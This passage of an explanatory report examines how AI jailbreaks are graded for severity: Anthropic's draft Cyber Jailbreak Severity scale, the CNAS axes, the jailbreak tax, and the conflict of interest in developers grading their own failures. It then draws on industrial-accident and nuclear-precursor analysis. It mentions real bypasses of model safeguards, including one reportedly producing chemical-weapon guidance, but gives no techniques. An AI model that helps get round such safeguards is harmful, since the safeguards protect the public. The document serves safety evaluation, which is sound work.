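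Moussouris had predicted that any fix would make the model worse for defence. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argues that most organisations will never qualify for access to Mythos and must now do some of their security work with a weaker model. Meanwhile, attackers can use open-weight and foreign models that would find the same flaws. Anthropic promised to reduce wrongly blocked requests, but the large reduction it announced in August was for biology requests.

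According to Anthropic, the output that the new classifier blocks gave attackers no more help than they could get from Haiku 4.5 or other weaker models. Blocking it therefore prevents little harm directly. The main security benefit is a wider margin around the more dangerous requests, which justifies the burden on defenders only if techniques like Amazon's could be extended to those requests.

It is also unclear how much the fix contributed to the government's reversal. In *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Fox Business quotes Lutnick attributing the decision to a new evaluation of "diversion risks", an export-control term for the risk that a product will reach unauthorised users. DW describes a letter in which he also cited Anthropic's agreement to detect and address security risks proactively.

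## How the severity of a jailbreak is graded

Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how serious Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 was, and they had no common scale for comparing their views. When Anthropic announced the model's return on June 30, it listed four criteria for such a scale. A fuller draft followed within days, and Mitchell (2026) reported on it on July 3 in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. Anthropic is developing the scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks.

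### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it. Graders assign a level by scoring the jailbreak on four axes and adding up the scores.

Anthropic measures uplift, which it calls capability gain, against tools attackers already have, such as vulnerability scanners and public collections of exploits. A technique gets the top score of 4 if it produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, and its misuse would have severe consequences.

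Breadth is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack that the technique works on. A technique that works on only one software flaw scores zero. Breadth matters because an attacker can reuse a general technique on many targets, and because it is more likely to work at every step of a long attack.

Ease of weaponization depends on how much effort and skill an attacker needs to turn a known technique into a working attack. Under the June criteria, a jailbreak that takes skilled prompting and many retries scores low, and one that works on the first or second try scores high. Skill here means skill with language models, whereas capability gain concerns expertise in cybersecurity, so a technique could be easy for anyone to use and still produce nothing that a cybersecurity expert would want.

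Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets zero.

The sum gives a provisional level, which graders may raise but not lower. They might raise it if a single output is dangerous enough by itself, such as a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. They might also raise it if the company has no quick fix or if an attacker could combine the jailbreak with others. The ban on lowering the level prevents a company from using its discretion to reduce an embarrassing result, although the company can still influence the four scores that make up the sum.

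If a jailbreak scores zero on capability gain, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Without this rule, a well-known, effortless trick that unlocks only harmless output could score high enough on the other axes to outrank an obscure technique that helps experts break into networks.

The rule makes sense for ranking harm, but it discards information useful for predicting worse jailbreaks. If a researcher demonstrates a technique only on tasks that free tools can already do, the graders give it zero for capability gain and don't have to measure its breadth. A technique that would work on every cyber request then gets the same grade as one that works only on the harmless tasks in the demonstration.

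Amazon's bypass could have received a grade of CJS-0, because much weaker models could do the same work. That grade is little evidence that the safeguards would hold against a more dangerous request, unless graders also try the technique on harder tasks.

### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

The same jailbreak can also get different grades at different times. Anthropic gives the example of someone jailbreaking a model and getting it to find Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021.

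In two versions of the example, the jailbroken model finds Log4Shell in December 2021, and Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could find it then. The jailbreak gives an attacker a new capability, so it gets a higher grade. In the third version, the model finds the flaw today. Every scanner now detects it, so the capability gain is zero and the grade is CJS-0, even though the model behaves in essentially the same way in all three versions. The rule that graders may not lower a level applies only within one assessment, so a later assessment can still reach a lower grade.

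Grading a jailbreak by how much it helps attackers beyond the tools already available to them is the right way to estimate harm, but it makes the grade a poor measure of how well the safeguards work. If the average grade of a company's reported jailbreaks fell from CJS-2 to CJS-1 over a year, the company might have improved its safeguards, or a competitor might have released a capable open-weight model that made the same failures less useful to attackers. Distinguishing these explanations would require a second measure that does not depend on other tools, such as how many hours testers need to find a jailbreak.

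### The quality of jailbroken output

Capability gain also depends on how good the model's answers are after the jailbreak. Under Anthropic's rubric, a technique scores lower if it produces many wrong outputs and the attacker needs expertise to pick out the right ones. A list of 50 supposed flaws, only two of them real, may save an expert some time but would be nearly useless to a novice.

In 2025 Nikolić and colleagues measured this loss of quality in *The Jailbreak Tax*. It is hard to check whether instructions for a weapon are correct, so they made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, in subjects such as mathematics and biology. They then jailbroke the models and compared the accuracy of the answers with that of the same models without the added refusals. The tax is

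$$t = \frac{A_{\text{base}} - A_{\text{jailbroken}}}{A_{\text{base}}}$$

where each A is a share of correct answers and the jailbroken share counts only questions that the model did answer. Eight jailbreaks tested on five sets of questions reduced accuracy, in the worst case by 92 per cent on mathematics. A tax of that size would turn a model that gets 90 per cent of questions right into one that gets about 7 per cent right.

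*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, from 2026, reports that this tax is small for the most advanced models. The earlier result therefore gives little reason to assume that a jailbroken frontier model will give bad advice. The tax can still be large for particular attacks. The two jailbreaks of Claude Opus 4 that Cunningham and colleagues tested on difficult science questions had taxes of about 56 and 34 per cent by the same formula. Graders would have to measure the tax for each technique and model.

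How much the tax reduces severity depends on the alternatives. Let C be the share of tasks that the model completes without safeguards, and B the share that the best freely available tool completes. A rough measure of the gain is

$$\text{gain} = C(1-t) - B$$

which falls to zero when t = 1 − B/C. Suppose the unguarded model completes 80 per cent of some set of tasks and the best free tool completes 50 per cent. A tax of 10 per cent leaves the attacker with a model that completes 72 per cent, a gain of 22 points. A tax of 37.5 per cent removes the whole gain. If a new open-weight model raises B to 70 per cent, a tax of just 12.5 per cent is enough to remove it. Averages can mislead here, because a heavily taxed model might still complete a few dangerous tasks that no free tool can.

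Most trivial jailbreaks provide no evidence about the jailbreak tax, which is the loss of ability that a jailbreak can cause. Swearing requires very little ability, so an observer who sees a model swear cannot tell whether the same technique would ruin its answers to a difficult technical problem.

### The CNAS axes

Four days before Anthropic listed its criteria, CNAS proposed that the government assess jailbreaks on four axes of its own.

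| CNAS axis | Range, from less to more serious | Closest CJS axis |
|---|---|---|
| Universality | One prompt; many prompts in one domain; many across several domains | Breadth |
| Depth | One exchange; a longer conversation; long tasks that the model carries out as an agent | None |
| Unlocks | Minor or already available capabilities; severe harms otherwise out of reach | Capability gain |
| Diffusion | One sophisticated team; less skilled groups sharing methods; a technique, then a ready-made prompt, published openly | Discoverability, and partly ease of weaponization |

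CNAS's definition of universality is more useful for predicting whether a trivial jailbreak will also work in a high-stakes domain. Its top category covers techniques that work in several domains, so a jailbreak that unlocked both obscene stories and help with malware would rate highly. Anthropic's scale measures breadth only across cyber tasks, so the obscene stories would not affect the score.

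The CJS scale also has no separate score for depth, which is how long a jailbreak keeps working during a conversation. Depth matters because serious misuse usually takes many exchanges. Graders might take it into account under capability gain or ease of weaponization, but two jailbreaks with the same scores could still differ greatly in depth.

CNAS does not assign points to its axes or add them up. It recommends that the government match its response to the assessment. The options for the model itself range from patching the jailbreak to requiring users to verify their identity or cutting off public access. The government could also protect likely targets, for example by helping to secure vulnerable computer systems if a jailbreak had made cyberattacks easier for many people.

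### Later proposals and a biological counterpart

In late November 2026, Anthropic's page still called the CJS scale an early draft. But on November 10, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had proposed a system that rates jailbreaks by capability gains, scope and how easy they are to deploy. The new system may have grown out of Anthropic's draft, since Anthropic is a member of the Forum and the criteria closely resemble its own.

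Biology has no equivalent scale in wide use. The nearest thing is BioTIER (Biological Targeted Information for Exclusion and Refusal), a refusal benchmark that Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues introduced in July 2026. According to SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, it tests whether a model refuses dangerous biological requests while still answering legitimate ones, which make up the vast majority. A model's result can indicate how well its safeguards are calibrated, but it does not grade the severity of a particular jailbreak.

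BioTIER could still help someone build such a scale. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that developers draw on standards like it when they write their rubrics. Such a benchmark has to separate dangerous biological information from the rest, and graders would need the same distinction to score what a jailbreak had unlocked. Capability gain would probably be harder to measure in biology than in cybersecurity, though, because nobody can safely test instructions for making a pathogen by following them. In cybersecurity, Anthropic could give Amazon's tasks to weaker models and see whether the code worked.

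### Why a grade is not a probability

A jailbreak graded CJS-3 is more serious than one graded CJS-2, but the grades do not give the probability that anyone will use either jailbreak to cause harm. The levels also cannot be converted into amounts of expected harm, because "several times more serious" does not specify the size of each step. A CJS-4 jailbreak would be 27 times as serious as a CJS-1 if each step meant three times as serious, and 1,000 times as serious if each step meant ten times.

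People who manage software flaws have already run into this problem. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which Anthropic cites as a model, rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites research in which choosing flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone worked no better than choosing at random. The industry therefore developed a separate tool, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), to estimate the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days. It uses more than 1,400 features of each flaw, along with data on attacks from security companies. With EPSS, an organisation can reportedly get the same reduction in risk with an eighth of the work.

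A jailbreak version of EPSS would need similar data on attempted misuse. Many companies can observe traces of attacks on software, but usually only the developer of a commercial chatbot can examine the private conversations in which people try to misuse it. The probability would also depend on where the model is deployed. As Resilient Cyber points out, the same technique poses a very different risk in a customer service chatbot than in a model that can operate a company's computer systems unsupervised.

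Adding scores is also a problem because high scores on some axes can compensate for a score near zero on another. When an attack requires several steps, its probability of success is the product of the steps' probabilities, so one very small probability makes the product small. The probabilities in this example are invented, and each assumes that the attacker has managed the previous step.

| | Attacker obtains the technique | Attacker gets it to work | It covers every step of the attack | Sum | Product |
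|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 1.81 | 0.8% |
| Jailbreak B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.80 | 21.6% |

A is very slightly worse than B by the sum, but by the product B is about 27 times as likely as A to lead to a successful attack.

This doesn't mean that addition is always wrong. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

$$\log(p_1p_2p_3) = \log p_1 + \log p_2 + \log p_3$$

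In base 10, the sums of the logarithms are about −2.09 for A and −0.67 for B, which puts B ahead by the correct factor. Anthropic calls its scale "logarithmic in spirit", so adding the scores could approximate multiplication if one point on any axis always stood for the same multiple, such as ten. Someone would have to establish those multiples from data. Even then, a score cannot fall below zero, whereas the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit. If the lowest score on an axis stood for one chance in 10,000, the scale would overstate the danger of anything less likely.

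Anthropic avoids this problem for capability gain with its stopping rule, which works like multiplying by zero, but the other axes have no such rule. A powerful technique known only to one trusted reporter scores zero for discoverability but could still reach a high level through the other three scores. That makes sense for deciding how urgently to fix it, because the secret might leak or someone else might find the same technique. But a high level does not mean that criminals are likely to use the technique this month.

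### Developers grading their own failures

The scores also depend on who assigns them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that developers usually grade jailbreaks of their own models, often with rubrics that outsiders can't see. A finding that one company puts in its most serious category may hardly interest another. Developers also have a reason to understate severity, since they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. Gleave draws on his experience at FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers before release. He reports that these developers listen to the findings but dispute how severe they are.

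Some findings may never get a grade. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI, with redacted evidence that it had produced detailed guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the CJS scale and want other developers to adopt a common version that also covers other catastrophic risks. They ask companies to publish rubrics detailed enough for an outside expert to apply. They also want an independent expert to be able to hear appeals if a company grades its own jailbreaks. Senior managers would have to approve any decision to overrule the expert, and the company would include such decisions in its published statistics. Barton-Cooper and Gleave eventually want a third party to receive and grade reports for the whole industry, much as the CERT Coordination Center has handled reports of software flaws since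 1988.

The conflict of interest would remain even with a published rubric, because the scores still require judgement. The incentive to underestimate is strongest for capability gain, where a zero ends the assessment. A developer can influence that score by choosing which weaker models to compare with its own and which tasks to give them. People who report jailbreaks may have the opposite incentive, particularly when a higher grade brings a larger bounty or more attention.

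Resilient Cyber has a similar concern about the scale itself, because the companies writing it also make the models it will rate. The newsletter would prefer an independent organisation to take over the work, and considers the AI Vulnerability Scoring System from OWASP, a software security group, the most natural place for it. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project and acknowledges the bias. The OWASP system covers many kinds of AI vulnerability besides jailbreaks and had reached only version 0.8.

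An outside grader would also need more help from developers than graders of ordinary software flaws do. Anyone with a copy of a program can usually reproduce a flaw in it. An outsider might be able to reproduce a jailbreak of a model like Fable 5, although Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that trying to obtain harmful outputs violates developers' usage policies. But the outsider would also need a version without the safeguards to measure how much of the model's capability the jailbreak unlocked, and only the developer can provide one.

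## What industrial safety found about minor accidents as predictors

Industrial safety researchers have argued since the 1930s about whether minor accidents predict disasters. They have had far more data than anyone has about jailbreaks, but for decades many confused how often small accidents happen with why they happen.

### Heinrich's two claims

In 1931 H. W. Heinrich, who had worked mostly in insurance, published *Industrial Accident Prevention*. He estimated from insurance claims that of every 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and one causes a disabling injury. Textbooks usually draw these figures as a triangle with the disabling injury at the top. Heinrich wanted employers to pay attention to the common accidents that cause little or no injury as well as the rare ones that disable someone.

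*Examining Factors That Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (2018), a study of more than 25,000 workplaces, separates two claims in the theory that grew out of this work. The first is that accidents form a triangle, with many minor ones for each serious one. The second, the common-cause hypothesis, is that the two kinds have similar causes.

The ratio alone doesn't make minor accidents useful predictors. Like the MLCommons averages, it cannot show whether minor and serious failures occur in the same places, since one factory could have most of the harmless accidents and another all the disabling injuries. If the ratio held at every workplace and in every year, minor accidents would be good predictors of serious ones, but it would probably stay that steady only if the two shared causes.

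The ratio varies a lot. *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents* (Wright, 2002) reviews several attempts to measure it. Frank Bird analysed about 1.75 million accident reports from 297 companies. For each serious injury, he found ten minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 incidents without visible damage. A study of West German records estimated 70,000 near accidents for each death. Accidents involving railway maintenance workers hardly fit a triangle, because a train usually either misses the worker or kills them. Heinrich's figures are also impossible to check. According to Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, the safety specialist Fred Manuele pointed out that Heinrich changed the ratio in later editions without explanation and that the original files no longer exist.

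The ratio can also change over time. The 1980 edition of Heinrich's book reports that the US injury rate fell by 80 per cent over 40 years, while the rate of deaths and permanent total disabilities fell by 67 per cent. The proportion of injuries that caused death or permanent total disability must therefore have risen by about 65 per cent (0.33 / 0.20 = 1.65).

### Do small and large accidents share causes?

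Heinrich's evidence for shared causes came from 50,000 accidents that he sorted by cause. The mix of causes looked much the same for major injuries, minor injuries and accidents without injury. But he allowed only one cause per accident, apparently chose it himself, and did not report checking whether anyone else would have chosen the same one.

The 1980 edition, with Dan Petersen and Nestor Roos as co-authors, rejected the idea. It pointed out that handling materials accounted for 25 per cent of temporary disabilities but only 6 per cent of deaths and permanent total disabilities. Electricity accounted for 13 per cent of deaths and permanent total disabilities but almost no temporary disabilities. However, these figures group accidents by type, and different types could have the same underlying cause. Poor training, for example, could cause both a strained back and an electrocution.

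Wright finds similar problems in studies on both sides. At a Shell site in Texas, Lozada-Larsen and Laughery compared 408 major injuries with 6,435 minor ones and found that workers had been doing much the same things before both kinds of injury. For example, 29 per cent of the major injuries and 28 per cent of the minor ones happened while people were assembling or dismantling equipment. Wright objects that what workers were doing is not the same as what caused their injuries. Salminen and colleagues compared 20 fatal accidents in southern Finland with 79 other serious ones and found a significant difference in the overall pattern of 14 contributing factors. They did not test which factors differed, and they included no near misses.

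Wright then designed her own test, using 240 incidents from one British train company. Of these, 17 had killed or injured someone, 25 had caused only damage, and 198 were near misses. The records came from formal inquiries, investigations of trains that had passed signals at danger, and a confidential scheme for drivers to report problems. She identified 750 contributing causes and classified them into 21 kinds, such as lapses of attention, poor training and badly designed equipment. Because investigators look harder at fatal accidents and so tend to find more causes, Wright compared each cause's share of the total rather than absolute numbers.

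Only three of the 21 causes differed significantly between the levels of severity, and all three were more common in the serious accidents. Inadequate procedures made up 16.6 per cent of the causes of fatal and injury accidents but 6.9 per cent of the causes of near misses. The figures were 10.2 and 2.3 per cent for errors where the person lacked the necessary knowledge, and 7.7 and 0.7 per cent for training. Wright concluded that the results gave "qualified support" to the common-cause hypothesis. *Near Miss Versus Accident Causation in the UK Rail Industry* (Wright and van der Schaaf, 2005) makes the same kind of comparison.

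Finding three differences out of 21 is weaker support than it may seem, because the fatal and injury accidents supplied only 78 of the 750 causes, so the test could easily miss real differences. At the thresholds used, a cause that made up 5 per cent of the total for near misses and damage would have had to make up about 14 per cent for fatal and injury accidents before the difference counted as significant. Wright had also tightened the thresholds to avoid false positives from making many comparisons. This is normally cautious, but here it favours the hypothesis, which predicts no differences. When she grouped the causes into four broad categories, two would have differed at the usual 5 per cent level without the tightening.

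Another flaw works in the opposite direction. Managers investigated the serious accidents, but many of the near misses came from drivers' own reports. Wright suspects that managers found more failures of training and procedure partly because they were used to looking for them.

The railway was also a favourable place to test the hypothesis. A driver who passes a red signal has already defeated one of the main protections against a collision, and whether the train hits anything depends on the track layout and other traffic. Wright notes that the company recorded an incident as having no potential for damage if the layout made a collision impossible, even though its causes might be the same as at a more dangerous signal. In *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents*, Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf (2007) studied signals passed at danger on Dutch railways and again found the same patterns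 of causes in accidents and near misses.

### From causes to prediction

Wright sets aside studies that compare only numbers of accidents, because they contain no information about causes. That is reasonable for testing the common-cause hypothesis, but those studies are relevant to a manager who wants to predict explosions from injury figures, because the manager needs to know whether the two rise and fall together.

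Studies of whether minor accidents predict serious ones have had mixed results. In oil-industry statistics that the safety researcher Groeneweg cites, deaths correlated at 0.66 with injuries that kept people off work and at 0.47 with milder injuries that only restricted their duties. The statistics appear to be raw counts rather than rates, so part of the correlation may reflect how much work people were doing. In chemical plants, Tinline and a colleague found no correlation between lost-time injuries and accidental releases of chemicals, either within companies or between them.

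The safety researcher Andrew Hale found a likely reason at a Dutch chemical plant. Almost all the lost-time injuries there happened during activities such as walking around the site and using the stairs, which had nothing to do with the chemical process. Near misses can mislead even when they are the same general kind of event as the accidents being predicted. At one road junction, an observer counted 665 near-collisions over three days and compared them with 378 crashes from the previous five years. Left turns had caused 142 of the crashes but very few of the near-collisions.

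Hale therefore proposed a separate triangle for each type of event, and suggested that only near misses that could have become serious were likely to share causes with serious accidents. In 1998, Kaplan and colleagues found some support for this in 371 reports of blood transfusion errors. They sorted near misses by how much harm each could have done. The causes of near misses and completed accidents did not differ significantly when the actual or potential harm was death or serious injury, but they did when there was no actual or potential harm. The comparison used a very strict threshold for significance, so it could have missed differences among the serious events.

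Deciding which near misses could have killed someone is difficult. In the British railway scheme, drivers' ratings implied that a third of reported incidents could have been fatal. Wright thinks some drivers may have exaggerated to be taken seriously, or imagined every possible failure happening at once. The administrators tried their own rating system, but it was unreliable.

A simple total can still be badly misleading. Suppose a plant has 990 falls and cuts a year, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of being fatal, and ten leaks, each with a 1 in 100 chance of causing a fatal explosion. If the falls and cuts halve and the leaks double, the total drops from 1,000 to 515, but the expected number of fatal accidents nearly doubles, from about 0.11 to 0.20 a year.

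### Texas City

BP made roughly this mistake at its refinery in Texas City, where an explosion on 23 March 2005 killed 15 people and injured 180. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), operators restarting a processing unit pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out. A faulty gauge showed the level falling, and a separate high-level alarm failed to sound. The liquid overflowed into a drum with a stack open to the air, shot out of the top and formed a vapour cloud, which ignited. Everyone who died was in or near temporary trailers close to the drum.

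Eight months earlier, the refinery's managers had told BP's head of refining that their recordable injury rate was the "best ever". Executives considered intervening further but decided against it because the injury rate had improved. Yet leaks and other losses of containment had risen 52 per cent, from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. The refinery's business plan, dated eight days before the explosion, included a warning that someone would probably die at the site within the next 12 to 18 months.

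The Chemical Safety Board found eight previous serious releases from the same stack, only two of which the refinery had investigated as safety incidents. During the previous five years, the liquid in the tower had risen above the gauge's range in more than three-quarters of startups, and in nearly half it had stayed there for over an hour. These events would not necessarily have affected the injury rate, because a tower can overfill without hurting anyone.

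At the board's urging, BP commissioned an independent review of its five US refineries, chaired by former Secretary of State James Baker. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker panel, concluded that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence that it was controlling the risk of major accidents. The panel did not investigate the cause of the explosion. Injury rates mostly count events such as falls and vehicle accidents, which usually hurt one person at a time. Explosions are too rare to affect the rates much, and preventing them depends on different work, such as inspecting pipes, testing alarms and maintaining relief valves.

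The Baker panel did not think BP was unusual in relying on injury rates, which US regulators required companies to record. It recommended that BP also count containment failures and measure the current condition of its defences, for example by tracking overdue inspections.

Even these better indicators can be misread. BP's refinery at Whiting, Indiana, reported 881 overdue inspections for 2004 when it counted whole piping systems, and 60,030 when it counted the individual points where inspectors measure pipe thickness. Other refineries used only one of the two methods, so their totals were hard to compare. The panel also warned that equipment can fail even when every inspection is up to date.

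### Testing the same defences

The railway, transfusion and refinery cases support a narrower rule than Heinrich's: minor events help to predict major ones when they test the same defences. An overfilled tower is more likely at a refinery with bad gauges and alarms, so it should raise the estimated risk of an explosion. A fall on the stairs is about as likely whether or not the alarms work, so it should barely change that estimate.

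A badly run company might neglect both its handrails and its alarms, which could explain some of the correlation in the oil-industry figures. But a company can also improve its handrails while its alarms deteriorate, especially if it rewards managers for lower injury rates, as BP did.

If a separate classifier guards requests about pathogens, a chatbot that swears is weak evidence of catastrophic misuse risk, just as a fall on the refinery stairs is weak evidence of explosion risk. A technique that gets past that classifier is more like an overfilled tower. Even if the only answer anyone obtained with it was harmless, a safeguard against catastrophe has failed.

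## How nuclear regulators turn near misses into probabilities

An overfilled tower raises the risk of an explosion, but estimating by how much requires a model of everything else that would have to go wrong. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has been making this kind of estimate for reactors since 1979. In its Accident Sequence Precursor programme, analysts calculate the probability that a near miss would have ended in core damage, which happens when a plant can no longer cool its fuel.

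The programme grew out of the *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, the first attempt to calculate the risk of accidents at commercial nuclear plants. In 1978 a review committee recommended that the NRC analyse real events at working plants in the same way. The Three Mile Island accident followed in March 1979, and the NRC set up the programme that summer. According to Sattison's *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (2004), people urgently wanted to know how close other plants had come to the same outcome.

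In September 1977, a relief valve at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio opened nine times and then stuck open. The same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island 18 months later. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) puts the probability that the Davis-Besse event would lead to core damage at about 1 in 1,000.

### Screening the reports

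US law requires nuclear plants to report any failure of a safety function and any departure from their licence conditions. The NRC permanently stations inspectors at each plant, who would probably notice a missing report, and the penalties for not reporting can be severe. Sattison describes compliance as "virtually absolute."

Reviewers at Idaho National Laboratory check each report against a list of criteria. They select an event if, for example, the reactor shut down unexpectedly and something else went wrong, the plant lost outside power, or a safety system could not have worked. They can also select any other event that, in their experience, could have led to core damage. They screen out about 85 per cent of reports.

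An NRC analyst then examines the remaining events and can often rule one out without a full analysis. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) gives several examples. At Dresden 2 in Illinois, workers found air in the pipes of an emergency cooling system, but a later study showed that the system would still have worked. At Watts Bar 2 in Tennessee, an operator closed the wrong valve while the backup system was out for maintenance. The plant lost both halves of a cooling system, but only for four minutes, so the added risk was very small.

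For events that pass this stage, the analyst uses a computer model of the particular plant. The analyst must establish what failed, for how long, and whether the crew could have repaired it or found another way to cool the reactor. A second analyst checks the work, and the plant's owner has 30 days to comment on any event the NRC classes as a precursor.

### Event trees

The plant model consists largely of event trees. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a loss of outside power, and branches at each defence according to whether it works. Each path ends with the core either safely cooled or damaged.

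A hypothetical plant loses outside power once every 50 years on average. It has two emergency diesel generators, either of which can power the cooling pumps, and each fails 10 per cent of the time. If both fail, there is a 5 per cent chance that the crew will not restore outside power before the core overheats.

| Generator A | Generator B | Outside power | Result | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
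| Starts | Not needed | Not needed | Core cooled | 0.9 |
| Fails | Starts | Not needed | Core cooled | 0.09 |
| Fails | Fails | Restored in time | Core cooled | 0.0095 |
| Fails | Fails | Not restored in time | Core damage | 0.0005 |

The last probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0005. The plant loses outside power 0.02 times a year, so this path leads to core damage 0.02 × 0.0005 = 0.00001 times a year, or once in 100,000 years.

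Real models are much larger, and they use a second kind of diagram, a fault tree, to calculate the probability at each branch by combining the possible failures of pumps, valves, power supplies and people. Even the deliberately simple model of one common reactor type in *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models* (Ayoub, Kröger and Sornette, 2021) has 11 event trees, 77 fault trees and more than two million combinations of failures.

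To analyse a near miss, the analyst finds the matching path in the tree, sets whatever failed to a probability of 1, and leaves everything else at its normal probability. If the invented plant loses outside power and generator A fails, the result is

$$1 \times 1 \times 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.005$$

This figure, 1 in 200, is the conditional core damage probability. It measures how much protection remained after the failures that actually happened.

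Generator B keeps its 10 per cent chance of failure in this calculation even though it started. If analysts treated every success as certain, they would always get a probability of zero, because the core was not damaged. The method therefore treats failures as certain but successes as partly luck. This is reasonable for a single event, but it causes problems when someone adds up many events.

Analysts must also consider whether the cause of one failure could have affected other equipment. If bad fuel stopped generator A, generator B may have the same fuel. Ayoub and colleagues assume that between 2 and 20 per cent of failures in a set of identical machines come from a shared cause. If the share is 20 per cent, generator B's chance of failing once A has failed rises from 10 to about 28 per cent, and the conditional probability of core damage rises from 0.005 to 0.014.

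They also include a much smaller allowance for causes that affect several different systems at once, such as bad procedures or a poor safety culture. Most plant models leave these causes out.

The NRC's calculation stops at core damage, which does not necessarily harm the public because a containment building surrounds the reactor. As a rule of thumb, Ayoub and colleagues assume a 10 per cent chance that core damage leads to a large early release of radioactive material.

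### Faults found before they matter

Eight of the ten precursors in 2024 were faults that existed for some time without anything else going wrong, such as a generator that would not have worked if the plant had needed it. The risk from such a fault depends on how long it lasted. If core damage would occur at an average frequency of λ per year, the probability of at least one occurrence in T years is 1 − exp(−λT). Ayoub and colleagues calculate this once with the fault and once without it:

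$$\Delta CDP = \left(1-e^{-\lambda_{\text{fault}}T}\right)-\left(1-e^{-\lambda_{\text{normal}}T}\right)$$

ΔCDP is the increase in core damage probability above the plant's normal risk. Regulators subtract the normal risk because it would have been present anyway.

In the invented plant, a broken generator A raises the frequency of core damage from 0.00001 to 0.0001 a year (0.02 × 0.1 × 0.05). Suppose the fault lasts 94 days, as one did at the Waterford plant in Louisiana in 2024. T is 94/365, or about 0.258 years. The probability of core damage over that period is about 2.6 in 100,000 with the fault and 0.26 in 100,000 without it, so the fault adds about 2.3 in 100,000.

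The same fault would have added only about 1 in a million if someone had found it after four days. Plants therefore reduce risk by testing their backup equipment often, even if the tests don't prevent faults. It can be hard to tell when a fault began. If a generator fails its monthly test, investigators may conclude that it had been unable to work since the last test it passed.

Overlapping faults need particular care. If generator B had also been out for maintenance on five of the 94 days, the frequency of core damage on those days would have been 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001 a year, ten times as high as with one generator out. The total added probability would rise to about 3.6 in 100,000, and those five days would account for almost 40 per cent of it. Analysts search a plant's other reports for such overlaps, but the NRC acknowledges that they can miss some, because plants often do not have to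 report the failure of a single machine that has a backup. Analysts must also avoid counting routine maintenance twice, since the plant models already allow for some.

In a more realistic case, Ayoub and colleagues modelled the loss of one of three backup feedwater pumps for a month. The frequency of core damage rose from 3.9 to 7.4 per 100,000 years, which added about 2.9 in a million to the probability of core damage over the month.

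### Thresholds and recent results

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page sets three thresholds, which apply both to conditional probabilities and to increases in probability.

| Class | Probability of core damage |
|---|---|
| Precursor | At least 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Important precursor | At least 1 in 10,000 |
| Significant precursor | At least 1 in 1,000 |

The lowest threshold is sometimes higher for events that begin with a reactor shutdown or a loss of power, because they must also be at least as risky as a permanent loss of the plant's normal feedwater and steam condenser with all its safety equipment working. This rule keeps routine shutdowns out of the results, but the risk of that reference event differs between plants, so an event at one plant can be excluded while a less risky event at another counts as a precursor. In March 2024, a transformer fire at Waterford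 shut down the reactor and cut outside power to some of its safety equipment. NRC estimated a conditional probability of 6 in a million, below Waterford's threshold of 18 in a million, so the fire was not a precursor. A loss of outside power at South Texas 1 that July was a precursor, with an estimated probability of 4 in a million.

Plants filed 165 reports in 2024. Reviewers selected 24 for analysis and found nine precursors among them. A tenth, the 94-day generator fault at Waterford, was identified through an inspection and had no event report, so even a compulsory reporting system can miss important faults. Six of the ten precursors involved faults in emergency diesel generators or their supporting equipment.

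Not all of the ten precursors have precise probabilities. If NRC inspectors have already assessed the risk of a fault, the programme usually adopts their rating, which is a colour representing a range of probabilities. Seven of the precursors in 2024 were rated "white", meaning an added probability of between 1 and 10 in a million.

From 2015 to 2024 the NRC found 74 precursors, the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began. Only two were important precursors, both losses of outside power, and together they accounted for about 65 per cent of the total risk from all 74. On average, each carried about 67 times as much risk as each of the other 72. A count of precursors alone would not show this difference.

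The NRC released *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026) in June 2026. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2026) on the same day, no event at a commercial nuclear plant in fiscal year 2025 met the criteria for an "abnormal occurrence", which the NRC must report to Congress. The NRC includes significant precursors in its report to Congress, so there were apparently none that year.

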